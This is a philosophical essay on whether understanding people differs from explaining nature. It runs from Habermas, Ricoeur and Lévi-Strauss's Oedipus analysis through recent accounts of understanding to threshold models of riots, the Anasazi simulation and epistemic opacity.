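In 1967 Jürgen Habermas, then a philosopher and sociologist in Frankfurt, agreed with Gadamer that interpreters stand inside a tradition, but thought that Gadamer trusted tradition too much. We inherit a tradition through language, which people also use to dominate one another. A sincere agreement may still be the result of force, for example if people who might have objected were never heard.

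Suppose many of the deaths in the thrower's street are caused by damp houses, and the landlord pays for a new pane each time without complaint because people go home once the window is broken. The neighbours tell the historian truthfully that they break it for the dead. If she only comes to share their understanding, she will miss that the custom spares the landlord a harder conversation about the damp.

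Habermas modelled his approach to such cases on psychoanalysis. The patient cannot say what his own symptom means, so the analyst needs a causal explanation of how the meaning became hidden from him in order to understand it. Gadamer replied that critics of tradition have a tradition too, and that a society, unlike a patient, has not asked its critics for treatment. This is a fair warning to anyone who claims to know what other people really mean. But the landlord is still open to criticism, because the historian can compare the death register with the state of the houses, and the neighbours can decide whether they agree with the results. Habermas was right that an interpreter sometimes has to step back from what people tell her and look for an explanation.

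### Ricoeur and the Oedipus myth

The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur made explanation a regular part of interpretation. He thought Dilthey had been wrong to assign explanation and understanding to different sciences, and that Gadamer had set truth too sharply against method. In a passage that *Dialectic of Understanding and Explaining* reproduces, he calls explanation the only methodical part of interpretation and says that understanding "precedes, accompanies, concludes, and thus envelops explanation". Bobb quotes his shorter formula, "To explain more is to understand better". *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* points out that declaring explanation out of place in the social sciences does little to stop attempts to explain human life in purely causal terms.

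Ricoeur started from the difference between speech and writing. If I don't follow what you are saying, I can ask you, and you can point to the thing you mean. A reader usually can't ask the author, and the things the author might have pointed to are gone. Ricoeur saw a benefit in this as well as a loss, because once a text no longer depends on its author's situation, readers can take it apart and study its structure. He developed the idea in "What is a text?" and "The model of the text", both in his *Hermeneutics and the Human Sciences*. "The model of the text" extends it to actions, which also have effects that the agent did not foresee and that later people go on judging.

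A reader has to begin with a guess, since nothing in a text shows which parts matter most. Someone who knows that Oedipus unknowingly killed his father and married his mother, and blinded himself when he found out, will probably guess that the story is about guilt or fate. This guess fits the main plot, but it doesn't help her see why the family's story begins with a man searching for his sister, or why there is a dragon in it.

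Ricoeur took the next stage from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. Lévi-Strauss, in *The Structural Study of Myth* (1955), wrote each event of a myth on a card as the shortest possible sentence. He then sorted the cards by what they had in common. He compared the myth to an orchestral score that somebody has copied out as a single line, so that the reader must work out which notes belong together. For Oedipus he proposed four columns:

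| Blood relations overrated | Blood relations underrated | Monsters killed | Difficulty in walking straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadmus looks for his sister Europa, whom Zeus has carried off | | Cadmus kills the dragon | |
| | The men who grew from the dragon's teeth kill one another | | Labdacus, father of Laius: perhaps "lame" |
| | Oedipus kills his father, Laius | | Laius, father of Oedipus: perhaps "left-sided" |
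| | | Oedipus defeats the Sphinx | Oedipus: perhaps "swollen foot" |
| Oedipus marries his mother, Jocasta | | | |
| | Eteocles kills his brother Polynices | | |
| Antigone buries her brother Polynices, although it is forbidden | | | |

We get the story by reading from left to right and down the page, but Lévi-Strauss also read column by column and found two oppositions. The first two columns contrast relatives who are too close with relatives who are not close enough. The other two concern the belief that human beings came out of the earth. The dragon is a creature of the earth, and by killing such monsters, men deny that they come from the earth. But in many mythologies, people who have just emerged from the earth limp or stumble, so Lévi-Strauss took the names in the last column to show that the earthly origin persists. He thought the myth dealt with an unsolvable contradiction between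 this belief and the knowledge that every child has a mother and a father. The myth likens this contradiction to one that people know from family life, which makes the belief easier to hold.

Linguists explain a speech sound by showing how it contrasts with the other sounds of the language, without appealing to causes or laws. Lévi-Strauss treated events in the same way. Ricoeur considered this important because it meant that explanation in the humanities need not come from physics.

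Ricoeur did not think an interpreter could stop at structural analysis. In a 1963 discussion, Lévi-Strauss told him that meaning always comes from combining elements that have no meaning themselves. Ricoeur answered that the cards in Lévi-Strauss's analysis of the Oedipus myth contain sentences, and that one has to understand a sentence before one can sort it. "Oedipus marries his mother" belongs in a column with "Antigone buries her brother" only for someone who knows what relatives owe each other. He added that the contradiction the analysis uncovers, over whether we are born from one source or two, matters only to beings who wonder where they come from.

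When the reader goes back to the story, she may notice that the Sphinx's riddle, in its usual form, is about feet. It asks what goes on four legs, then on two, then on three, and Oedipus, the man with the swollen foot, knows that the answer is a human being. He can say what human beings are in general, but he doesn't know whose son he is. The reader's first guess, about guilt, was not wrong, but she can now see Oedipus's guilt as part of a story about how little people know of their own origins. Ricoeur thought that a reader finally understands a text when she can see her own life in the light of it. She could not have reached this understanding from the columns alone, though she might never have paid attention to the feet without them.

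The analysis is less secure than the table makes it look. Lévi-Strauss introduced his arrangement "for the sake of argument" and expected that a specialist in Greek mythology could improve it. He pairs overrated kinship with the persistence of our earthly origin in one paragraph and with the attempt to escape that origin in the next. Ricoeur also did not settle the dispute between Hempel and Dray by allowing for this kind of explanation, since contrasts between events in a story cannot show which motive made a man throw a stone. When he wrote about action and history, he had to bring causes back in, and he relied on von Wright to do it.

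### When is one reading better than another?

Coherence is a poor guide to whether an interpretation is right. Geertz observed that nothing hangs together as well as a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story. Lévi-Strauss complained that some interpreters of myth could explain any evidence. If a myth has an evil grandmother in it, they conclude that grandmothers in that society are evil, and if the grandmothers turn out to be kind, they decide that the myth provides an outlet for repressed feelings. But his own analysis of the Oedipus myth, which sorts its events into columns, is open to the same complaint. He said that Homer's versions lack Jocasta's suicide and the blinding, but thought that both events would fit in easily. (In the *Odyssey*, Oedipus's mother does hang herself.) He put the blinding with the limping, as another way of being crippled, and the suicide with the dead monsters,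 as a case of self-destruction. If the suicide can go in the column for monsters, it is hard to think of an event that this scheme would exclude. He also counted Freud's theory as a version of the myth, so even a rival reading becomes material for his own.

He did name a better standard, that an analyst should be able to reconstruct the whole from a fragment. She could work out the columns from half the known versions, predict what sort of episode the others contain, and then read them to check.

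Ricoeur compared defending an interpretation to arguing a case in court. Each side gives reasons and tries to defeat the other's, and the judge decides what is most probable, though no single proof compels her. He held that a text allows more than one reading, but not just any reading. Unlike a court case, an interpretation never receives a final ruling, so someone can always challenge it again.

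Taylor suggested that one position is better than another if the people who hold it can understand both positions and their opponents cannot. He admitted that this will impress only people who already hold the better position. A worse weakness is that conspiracy theorists pass the test easily, because they always have an account of why other people disagree with them, usually that those people have been fooled or paid. Taylor's standard is useful only if evidence that doesn't depend on the disputed reading supports the account of the opponents' mistake.

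The same requirement gives the best answer to the general problem. Two interpreters need only data that they both read in the same way, not data free of all interpretation. Suppose the historian thinks that the crowd was mourning, and a colleague thinks that it was attacking the police. They still agree about what a funeral is and what counts as a police station. They can find out whether the crowd passed other windows on the way, and whether the stones stopped after the first pane broke. Answering these questions requires them to understand a good deal about the town, but nothing that favours either of them. Taylor is right that such evidence rests on further readings, but the two historians only have to trace it back to readings they share. If they share too few, one of them has to learn to see things as the other does before they can argue usefully, and this may not work.

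A reading also gains support when it fits evidence it was not made to explain. Geertz asked that the ideas behind an interpretation continue to make sense of new cases. The historian might find a ledger that a glazier, who died long before the riot, kept only for his accounts, with an entry for a single pane on the day after each burial in the parish.

Even so, the evidence may not rule out either reading, sometimes because both are true. If the man had died in a cell at that police station, the crowd was both mourning him and accusing the police by breaking its window.

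## Is understanding people a different achievement from understanding nature?

While Gadamer and Ricoeur were asking what it takes to understand a text, most philosophers of science avoided the word "understanding", largely because of Hempel. He wrote in 1966 that an answer can give someone "a sense of having attained some understanding" yet be useless to science, which needs answers that researchers can test. People may find a conspiracy theory more satisfying than a correct explanation. De Regt and Höhl, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, say he dismissed understanding as a psychological by-product of explanation.

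Many philosophers have rejected this judgement. Michael Friedman replied in 1974 that knowledge is also partly psychological, since knowing something requires believing it, yet hardly anyone concludes that knowledge is a matter of taste. From 2004 on, Henk de Regt argued that people can have the feeling of understanding without understanding, and vice versa. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a bicycle's pedals drive it forward when they are wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), de Regt's distinction helped open the way for two decades of new work on what understanding is, if it isn't a feeling.

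### Why did the coffee spill?

Stephen Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, describes a woman in a coffee shop who knocks her table with her knee and spills her coffee. Someone at the next table sees it and understands why the coffee spilled. Philosophers give at least four accounts of what this understanding consists of.

Grimm compares her with a man who only hears from a reliable friend that the knock spilled the coffee. He knows the cause, but he may not know whether a harder knock would have spilled the coffee too, or whether it would have spilled without any knock. For Grimm, to understand is to grasp how one thing depends on another well enough to work out what would have happened if things had been different. He applies this to larger subjects too, such as the New York subway. Someone may know hundreds of facts about it without knowing how it works, because he can't say what a change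 in one part would do to the others.

De Regt is more interested in the theories that scientists use. In his view, a scientist understands a phenomenon if she can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to her, and a theory is intelligible to her if she has the skill to use it. One sign of this skill is that she can see roughly what follows from the theory without calculating. Someone who knows the physics of liquids well can tell that a fuller cup would have spilled more easily, and that the same knock would hardly have disturbed a cup of honey. A theory may therefore be intelligible to one generation of scientists and not to another. Many of Newton's contemporaries could make no sense of a force that acts across empty space, but later physicists learned to work with it.

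For Michael Strevens, the witness understands the spill if she has a correct explanation of it, one that contains only the factors that made a difference. She can deduce the spill from the force of the knock and the fullness of the cup, and the steps of a good deduction mirror the way the causes produced the spill. She leaves out the colour of the cup. Strevens uses this idea to explain why simplified models can be so useful. Physicists often pretend that distant gas molecules exert no force on one another, and by doing so they show that these forces make no difference to the way pressure falls as a gas expands. Catherine Elgin draws from such models the more radical conclusion that people can understand something through a theory that is not strictly true.

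Kareem Khalifa equates understanding with knowing a correct explanation, and thinks scientists reach this knowledge by testing explanations against their rivals. If a knee caused a spill, a witness who has ruled out a lorry shaking the street or a waiter brushing past understands the spill better than one who happened to think of the knee. Khalifa agrees that understanding involves abilities, but calls them "especially unspecial", since people use the same ones whenever they test a hypothesis. Kelp groups him with Hempel among the "explanationists". De Regt and Höhl find his position somewhat ambiguous, because he wrote a book about understanding while denying that it is distinctively valuable.

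The four accounts usually agree on who understands, but they can disagree about people whose beliefs are true by luck. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a dyslexic reader with a history book full of errors, whose misreadings happen to turn every error into a truth. Kvanvig thinks she could come to understand the subject this way, because her beliefs are true and she sees how they fit together. Khalifa and Grimm deny this, and historians have reason to side with them, because a historian who correctly guesses a dead man's motive with nothing to support the guess cannot tell it apart from her wrong guesses.

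### Is *Verstehen* exempt?

Philosophers developed these accounts mainly for things like gases and spilled coffee, and Grimm (2009) explicitly set human action aside. Khalifa (2019), in *Is Verstehen Scientific Understanding?*, questions this division. Using examples from educational psychology and anthropology, he argues for at least a presumption that the new accounts also state necessary conditions for *Verstehen*. Anyone who thinks *Verstehen* is distinctive must then show what else it involves.

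Suppose a historian says she understands the custom of breaking a window after a funeral, and a colleague asks whether the neighbours would do the same for a child, or for a lodger who had arrived a month before. If she has no idea, he will doubt that she understands the custom. He will also want to know whether she has considered other explanations, for instance that the glazier pays boys to break the windows. If she has not, she has only what Weber called a plausible hypothesis.

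A neighbour who grew up in the street is harder to fit into this picture. He has never compared his view of the custom with a rival one, yet few people would say he understands the custom less well than the historian. Part of the answer may be that understanding comes in degrees. *Explicating objectual understanding* measures it by how well a person can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts and how well the person can justify relying on it. The neighbour would do very well on use and rather badly on justification, and the historian may do the reverse.

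Khalifa's argument does not show that *Verstehen* is the same thing as scientific understanding. Flying and shooting both require good eyesight, but they are different skills. *The Nature of the Humanities* (2017) maintains that the humanities have their own objects, aims and methods, which could be true even if all of Khalifa's conditions held for them. But defenders of this view can no longer support it by saying that physicists explain while historians understand.

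Grimm (2016), in *Why Study History?*, takes a view of history much like Khalifa's. He argues that historians and natural scientists both want to know how the parts of something depend on one another. For example, Alexander invaded India because he wanted to reach the ends of the world and believed that the invasion would take him there, so the invasion depended on his wish and his belief. Grimm prefers the word "depends" to avoid the dispute over whether reasons are causes, but it is doubtful that he succeeds. If Alexander would have stayed at home without that wish, then the wish was a cause on the view of causes most philosophers now accept.

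Grimm also considers whether scientists differ from historians in looking for general truths. A man who sees his wife's eyes water while she chops onions understands why. A chemist would explain it without mentioning onions, by describing a gas that irritates the nerve endings in any eye it reaches. Jenann Ismael (2017), in *Why (Study) the Humanities?*, explains why it is hard to generalise like this about people, without supposing that they escape the laws of physics. A toaster's wiring is fixed, and little except the lever and the timer affects what it does. But suppose a mother stops for coffee and sees her daughter, who should be in the library, with a boy the mother distrusts. She leaves unnoticed, wonders on the way home how much she doesn't know about her daughter, and ends up booking a table at a favourite old restaurant. Her decision depended on memories and plans that nobody else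 in the shop had. We can still understand it by finding out what it depended on, but that will tell us little about what another mother would do.

### Theory, story and empathy

Karsten Stueber (2019), in *The Ubiquity of Understanding*, accepts that all scientists seek understanding through explanation, but thinks the concept of understanding needs finer distinctions. Mantzavinos (2019), in *A Dialogue on Understanding*, reports that Stueber separates theoretical, narrative and empathic understanding. Natural scientists have only the first two. A geologist may use a general theory of erosion and also tell the story of how one river cut its valley, but cannot put herself in the river's place. Stueber finds that only researchers in the human sciences combine all three.

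In *Rediscovering Empathy* (2006), Stueber argues that we can see how a consideration could be another person's reason only by using our own ability to decide what to do. We pretend to have the other person's beliefs and desires, and set aside any of our own that they don't share. A theory could not replace this ability, he argues, because whether something is relevant to a decision depends on everything else the person thinks, and nobody has a theory that specifies what is relevant in every case. When we ask why the man outside the police station stayed, we think of his brother and the neighbours and never of the colour of the bus shelter, although we have no rule for ignoring it. This is an objection to Hempel, who thought that a historian with the right general rule could do without empathy. It does not answer Hempel's other point, that a historian who can re-enact a line of thought still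 needs evidence that the person followed it.

Mantzavinos wrote his paper as a conversation between Julie and a student who criticises Stueber. The student complains that philosophers use *Verstehen* for both a type of knowledge and a method. He accepts it as a type of knowledge and says psychologists can study how people acquire it. *Verstehen Naturalized* (2019) similarly describes understanding another person through empathy as a natural process that involves the brain. But the student calls the method useless because scholars do better to test hypotheses. He imagines a politician who orders the arrest of his opponents because he wants to stay in power. If researchers find the same motive behind his other acts, or behind similar arrests by other politicians, they have found a regularity. The student concludes that meaningful acts can still be explained causally.

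Julie objects that he hasn't said what makes a regularity causal, and he declines to choose a theory of causation. His argument still works against its targets, who think that meaningful acts are too individual to show any regularity, but not against Stueber, who doesn't deny that such acts show regularities. A researcher can recognise the same motive in a second politician, who closes newspapers instead of arresting anyone, only if she sees how closing newspapers would help him stay in power. On Stueber's account, she does this by reasoning as if she were the politician.

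Philosophers also disagree about whether narrative gives a special kind of understanding. Prescott-Couch (2024), in *Narrative Understanding*, discusses *Evicted* (2016), the sociologist Matthew Desmond's account of a group of landlords and tenants. Its causal claims are easy to summarise. Tenants who fear eviction don't ask for repairs, and evicted families lose their possessions, move to more dangerous districts and take their children out of school. But Desmond writes almost like a novelist, and defenders of narrative say that this is how readers learn what eviction means. Prescott-Couch asks what "means" could refer to here. If it refers to the effects of eviction, a list would be enough. If it refers to what the tenants think about eviction, researchers can report that psychological fact without telling a story. He concludes that stories give readers no special information but develop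 their intellectual skills and attune them to things in their social world that they would otherwise miss.

Like de Regt's account of theories, this account of narrative makes understanding a matter of skill. Taylor would say it leaves out a further sort of meaning, which belongs to shared practices such as renting and not to any tenant's mind. Hempel would also have recognised a danger in relying on stories. The philosopher David Velleman warns that readers who have settled how they feel about a course of events tend to believe they know how it came about.

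### Seeing the point of what someone does

Grimm argues in another 2016 paper, "How Understanding People Differs from Understanding the Natural World", that there is a kind of understanding we can have of people but not of gases. His example is a man devoted to collecting saucers of mud. An observer might know all the man's beliefs and desires, see how they fit together, simulate his thinking and predict which saucer he will pick up next. She could still be baffled by the project because she can't see what is good about it. Grimm thinks that to understand the man she would have to see his goal as worth wanting, and that this takes a different attitude from grasping how things depend on one another.

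Felipe Morales-Carbonell (2021), in *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves*, is not convinced that understanding people involves a different attitude from understanding nature. He takes Grimm to mean that we see another person's goal as desirable when we recognise that we could desire it ourselves. But we find out what people can desire in ordinary ways. We can infer that Sven can want chocolate from the fact that he has eaten it before, from his resemblance to his sister Sara, who likes it, or from being able to imagine him wanting it. We learn what we ourselves can want by the same means. What someone can want also depends on his circumstances and his past, such as whether chocolate has ever given him stomach ache. Morales-Carbonell therefore argues that, in many cases, seeing a goal as desirable is just another instance of grasping what depends on what.

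Morales-Carbonell allows for one exception. Someone who imagines herself in another person's position may find that she really does want what he wanted. She hasn't inferred this from his circumstances, and the wish doesn't make her act, because she only imagines being there. Morales-Carbonell considers this a distinct way of understanding someone and thinks it has value, but he does not think he has shown that social scientists need it.

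His argument against Grimm depends on equating "I could want this" with "this is worth wanting", but the two are different. A woman may know from experience that after three glasses of wine she will want to call her ex-husband. She knows what the desire depends on and could tell a friend how to prevent it, yet she sees nothing worthwhile in calling him. Grimm is therefore right that something is missing when we know only what a desire depends on.

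He may be wrong about what is missing. Dishaw (2024), in *Being Understood*, imagines Ava, who leaves a good job after twenty years because the work has become dull and makes no difference to the world. Her partner Mia answers that people of Ava's age often report less satisfaction with their lives and feel a need for change. Mia might be able to say quite accurately whether Ava would have resigned after ten years, or if she had been single. By the standards that Grimm applied to the coffee, Mia understands the resignation, but Ava can fairly complain that Mia hasn't understood her, because none of this was among her reasons. It would not help if Mia simply believed everything Ava told her about her reasons, because she would then be like the man who hears from a friend why the coffee spilled.

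Dishaw thinks Grimm asks too much when he says that to understand someone, we must regard their goal as good. On that view we could not understand people whose values we reject, or even people who disapprove of their own motives, such as a young scholar who believes he should spend June with his family but keeps thinking of the work he could do instead. An older colleague who no longer cares much about professional success can understand him, because she remembers how such reasons used to look to her. Dishaw concludes that we need only be able to see the reasons as good, in the way we see a stick in water as bent while knowing it is straight.

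Lilian O'Brien's *Rationalizing Inquiry and Historical Understanding* sets a stricter standard. It replies to Grimm's *The Epistemic Goals of the Humanities* (2024), which uses Tyler Stovall's history *Paris Noir* as a test case. O'Brien agrees with Grimm that readers of such a book learn how people in a certain world tend to behave, but adds that they also judge what those people did. Her example is Al Gore's concession of the 2000 American presidential election. Suppose he conceded to avoid political unrest. One voter who wanted him to fight on hears this reason and decides he was right. Another still thinks he should have held out longer, but sees that conceding was reasonable. O'Brien says that both now understand the concession. A third cannot see why avoiding unrest matters more than keeping the Republicans out of office. She has failed to understand Gore's act as a rational one, and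 if she goes on to ask what made him so anxious, she is asking about his psychology.

O'Brien's standard suits everyday conversation better than history. To understand people who burned witches, a historian should not have to conclude that the burnings were permissible, but she does have to see how they could look like a duty to people who believed that witches were killing their cattle. Dishaw's account requires exactly this, so it describes historical understanding better.

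The word "depends" tends to obscure the difference between two relations in these cases. Ava's resignation depended on her boredom, because she would have stayed if the work had been interesting. Her boredom also counted in favour of resigning, as rain counts in favour of taking an umbrella. The spill depended on the knock, but the knock did not count in favour of spilling. Dray was referring to what counts in favour of an act when he said that a historian shows it to have been the thing to do. Khalifa's conditions apply to people as much as to coffee, because an interpreter must still find out whether Ava left for the reason she gave. But seeing what counted in favour of an act is a further achievement, with no counterpart in understanding a spill.

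### Five conditions

Writers on this subject, from Droysen to Grimm, have set five main requirements for understanding. None of them drew up this list or argued for all of it in this form.

1. It shows what the phenomenon depends on. Weber, Grimm, Strevens and Khalifa require this, and Hempel required it in the narrower form of a derivation from laws. Gadamer did not require it of readers, because he thought that they look for the causes of a text only when they have failed to see how it could be true. Collingwood rejected laws in history, but he could have accepted that Caesar's act depended on Caesar's thought.

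2. A person can grasp it and use it. Grimm and de Regt defend this condition, and Prescott-Couch makes it the main benefit of reading narratives. Hempel rejected it because he thought that the quality of an explanation has nothing to do with its effect on anyone's mind. Khalifa accepts that people who understand something can use what they know, but denies that this is more than ordinary knowledge of an explanation.

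3. It makes acts intelligible by the agent's reasons. Collingwood, Dray, Stueber, Dishaw and O'Brien all hold this, though they disagree about whether the interpreter has to approve of the reasons. Hempel and Abel thought that imagining someone's reasons produces only hypotheses. Some critical theorists doubt that reasons matter so much, because people's own account of why they act often hides the power and economic pressure behind it. Habermas wanted interpreters to move back and forth between the two points of view.

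4. It gives the meaning that an act, text or practice has in its context. Dilthey came to think so in his last decade, and Winch, Taylor, Geertz and Ricoeur defended the condition after him. Mantzavinos's student accepts that acts have meaning but thinks that scholars can establish it by testing hypotheses, as in any other science. Prescott-Couch doubts that meaning is a special kind of information at all.

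5. It is open to dispute by interpreters who examine their own standpoint. This condition comes from Gadamer and Habermas, and Ricoeur's comparison with a court case supports it. Hirsch welcomed dispute but rejected the part about standpoints, because he held that a text means what its author meant, whoever reads it. Hempel wanted tests whose outcome does not depend on who carries them out. Natural scientists do not escape the condition altogether, however. Chakravartty (2025), in *Distinctively Scientific Understanding*, points out that people often disagree about how to interpret a theory or model as a description of the world. Physicists who use the same equations of quantum mechanics, and get the same results from them, still argue about what kind of world the equations describe.

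## What understanding does a computer simulation give?

In the thrower's street, twelve funerals each ended with a single broken pane and the thirteenth ended with a riot. Something may have made the thirteenth crowd angrier, as a historian would first suspect, but the thirteen crowds may also have been almost exactly alike. The American sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how nearly identical crowds can behave so differently, using a model that anyone can work through on paper.

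### A hundred people in a square

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. He assumes that people weigh benefits against costs, and that joining becomes less risky as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. A person's threshold is the point at which the benefits begin to exceed the costs.

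Suppose a hundred people are standing in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred are rioting. Now replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody else joins, because everyone else needs at least two rioters.

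In any crowd, the number of people rioting at the next step equals the number whose threshold is no higher than the number already rioting.

| Already rioting | Next step, thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | Next step, thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 |

In the second crowd, the riot stays at one person because nobody else will join a single rioter. Granovetter writes the rule as r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or less. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

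He imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals on the first evening and a demented troublemaker watched by solid citizens on the second, although ninety-nine of the hundred people are the same. Crowds can differ in this way by chance. If crowds of a hundred gathered at random in a city where all these thresholds were equally common, 37 per cent would contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14 per cent would contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. About half would therefore end with one rioter or none. The historian's thirteen funerals may have differed only in who attended.

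This explanation depends on people keeping strictly to their thresholds. If a second person in the crowd that stopped at one had thrown something by mistake, both people with threshold 2 would have followed, and the riot would have spread to everyone. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, tested how much such mistakes matter in a case where Granovetter had found outcomes to be extremely sensitive. When thresholds average 25 and follow a bell curve, a slight increase in their spread can raise the number of rioters from about six to nearly a hundred, and he could find no obvious sociological reason for the jump. Macy and Evtushenko drew crowds at random from a population at this tipping point. With strict thresholds, almost everyone rioted in a quarter of the crowds but not in the rest. When people acted against their threshold about 3 per cent of the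 time, almost everyone in every crowd rioted within 25 steps. Outcomes stayed hard to predict only in small groups, such as ten people. So chance differences in who turned up explain the contrast between funerals better if the crowds were small.

Researchers also find it hard to measure thresholds before people act. They can infer thresholds afterwards from the order in which people joined, but then the model fits by definition. Granovetter reports that David Dozier tried to avoid this problem, using data on when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's threshold depended on her circumstances, and then predicted the outcome in the other five. His predictions were far better than those of standard methods when the women's circumstances accounted for more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they accounted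 for less. However, nobody could have measured some of those circumstances in advance.

Granovetter says that he does not consider how people come to have their thresholds. He calls the concept "purely behavioral" and illustrates this with delinquent boys whom the sociologist David Matza interviewed. Most of them did not think stealing cars was right, or even particularly want to do it, but none could admit this without losing status in the group. An observer who knew only their low thresholds would think they were eager to steal. Similarly, two people outside the police station may both have a threshold of 30, one because he is afraid of arrest and the other because he thinks a proper mourning needs thirty people. In the model these two people are identical, and the riot takes the same course whether the crowd is mourning, protesting or celebrating a football result.

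### Growing a valley

When Granovetter assumed that people pay more attention to friends than to strangers, he could no longer derive the results mathematically, so a colleague simulated them on a computer. For most of the settings they tried, even the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 usually produced only one rioter. This was an early example of agent-based modelling. An agent is a simulated individual, such as a person, household or firm, with its own characteristics and rules, which responds to other agents and its surroundings.

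Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, trace social simulation back almost to the first programmable computers. One attraction was that programming a theory could expose gaps in it. Someone who states a theory in words can skip a step without noticing, but Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, observed in 1963 that a program will not run if a necessary mechanism is missing. However, a program may still run if its mechanism is wrong.

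Joshua Epstein, an American modeller, turned this discipline into a standard of explanation in 1999, with the motto "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence". Growing a social pattern means writing rules for individual agents, running them and seeing the pattern appear. Taken literally, the motto implies that growing a pattern is necessary for explaining it, but not that it is sufficient. Epstein called rules that generate the pattern a "candidate explanation".

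He and his colleagues made a stronger claim about a real case, Long House Valley, which covers 96 square kilometres of northeastern Arizona. Ancestral Puebloans, whom archaeologists have often called the Anasazi, grew maize there for centuries and left around 1300. Researchers had used tree rings, pollen and sediments to estimate how much maize each hectare could have produced each year, and archaeologists had surveyed the settlements.

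Axtell, Epstein and colleagues filled this landscape with simulated households of five people in *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi* (2002). Each household needs 800 kilograms of maize a year and can store two years' supply. If its stored maize and expected harvest will not last the coming year, it looks for a new plot. It takes the nearest free plot expected to yield enough food and settles within a kilometre of it, as close to water as it can. If there is no such plot, it leaves the valley. When a daughter is old enough to marry, she founds a new household.

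An earlier version produced far too many people, and every attempt to reduce the population by changing the households' characteristics made it collapse too soon. The researchers therefore let households differ in how long they lived, how long they stayed fertile and how readily they split, and let harvests vary more. They then searched for the values of eight parameters that brought the simulated population closest to the archaeological record.

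The best run closely follows the real population's rise and fall, though its numbers are too low for the first two hundred years and somewhat too high at the peak just after 1100. Simulated settlements cluster along the edges of the farming zones and move north over time, as the real ones did. After 1300, people remain in the simulated valley, whereas the real one emptied completely. Axtell and colleagues conclude that the land could still have fed a smaller population, so something besides hunger must have driven or drawn the last households away. They suggest that disease may have made matters worse, or that the remaining people were too few to keep up their institutions and decided to leave together.

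The simulated households care only about food, so the difference between their history and the real one indicates how much that motive leaves unexplained, as in Weber's treatment of the stock-exchange panic. Axtell and colleagues went further. They held that to explain a history is to specify agents whose behaviour generates it, and that by this criterion their account "goes a long way toward explaining this history".

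### Different rules, the same pattern

A count of rioters or a population curve summarises what many people did, and very different sets of actions can have the same summary. In Granovetter's square, all hundred people riot if their thresholds run from 0 to 99, if everyone has threshold 0, or if fifty people have threshold 0 and fifty have threshold 50. In general, everyone joins in if, at every stage, more people are willing to riot than are already rioting. Someone with a film of the evening could tell these three crowds apart, because the first riot grows by one person at a time, the second begins all at once and the third comes in two waves. But she could not use the film to tell apart two people who have the same threshold for different reasons.

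The valley model has this problem in a severe form. Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt it and found that its success depends on two adjustable numbers that determine how many households the land can feed. He compared the model with a calculation that includes no behaviour and assumes that the valley was always as full as the harvests allowed. Both versions fit best when the harvest is a little over half of the original estimate. The rules about when to move and where to plant improved the fit only modestly, so most of the fit came from the maize harvests and little from the part of the model meant to explain what people did. Gunaratne and Garibay (2020), in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, later treated the rule for choosing a plot as the unknown and had a program compare factors that the original model had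 left out.

The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff doubts that a good fit is much evidence for any such household rule, because indefinitely many other rules would fit as well. In *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, he contrasts the valley simulation with the simulation of a car crash. Engineers divide the car into small cells, measure their properties and calculate the damage from independently confirmed laws of mechanics. Nobody can confirm the household rules independently. The people of the valley left no documents about how they made decisions, and studies of other small farming societies have found widely differing attitudes to helping and sharing. An experimenter working with living people would have to show that the same rule holds for settlers in an empty valley, for farmers in a crowded one and for the last families in a failing one.

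At most, then, the model shows how the valley's history could have happened. Philosophers, following Dray, call this a how-possibly explanation. Grüne-Yanoff thinks even this is worth little when there are thousands of possibilities, because finding one leaves nearly all the work still to do. He compares such causal histories to Kipling's "Just So Stories", such as the one about how the leopard got its spots.

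This criticism is fair to the household rules but too harsh on how-possibly explanations in general. A single possible history is enough to refute the claim that things must have happened some other way. The economist Thomas Schelling showed with a simple model that people with only a mild preference for neighbours like themselves can end up in sharply segregated districts, so nobody can infer strong prejudice from a segregated map alone. Aldana, Barak Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Social Systems*, describe this as exploring what could happen in a different world. They warn against presenting it as the explanation of segregation in American cities, which most scholars attribute to long-term discrimination in policy, finance and urban development. Granovetter's square likewise shows that a large riot doesn't imply a crowd of radicals, even if no real crowd has ever had those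 thresholds.

### Control without insight

Every rule in the valley model is as easy to read as Granovetter's, but nobody could follow all the households through 550 simulated years. The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of epistemic opacity for such cases. In 2004 he called many simulations opaque because most of their steps cannot be directly inspected and verified (Doboszewski and Elder 2026, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*). Under his later, stricter definition, quoted in Ratti (2026), *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, a process is essentially opaque to a person at a given time if and only if it is impossible, given her nature, for her to know all the epistemically relevant elements of the process.

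Opacity in this sense is relative to a knower, so a simulation may be opaque to human beings but not to a creature that calculates much faster. The opacity also has to result from the knower's nature. A short program that a company keeps secret is not essentially opaque, because a person could read it if the company let her. The only relevant elements are those that bear on whether to believe the result, so it does not matter that nobody knows which memory chip stored a particular harvest.

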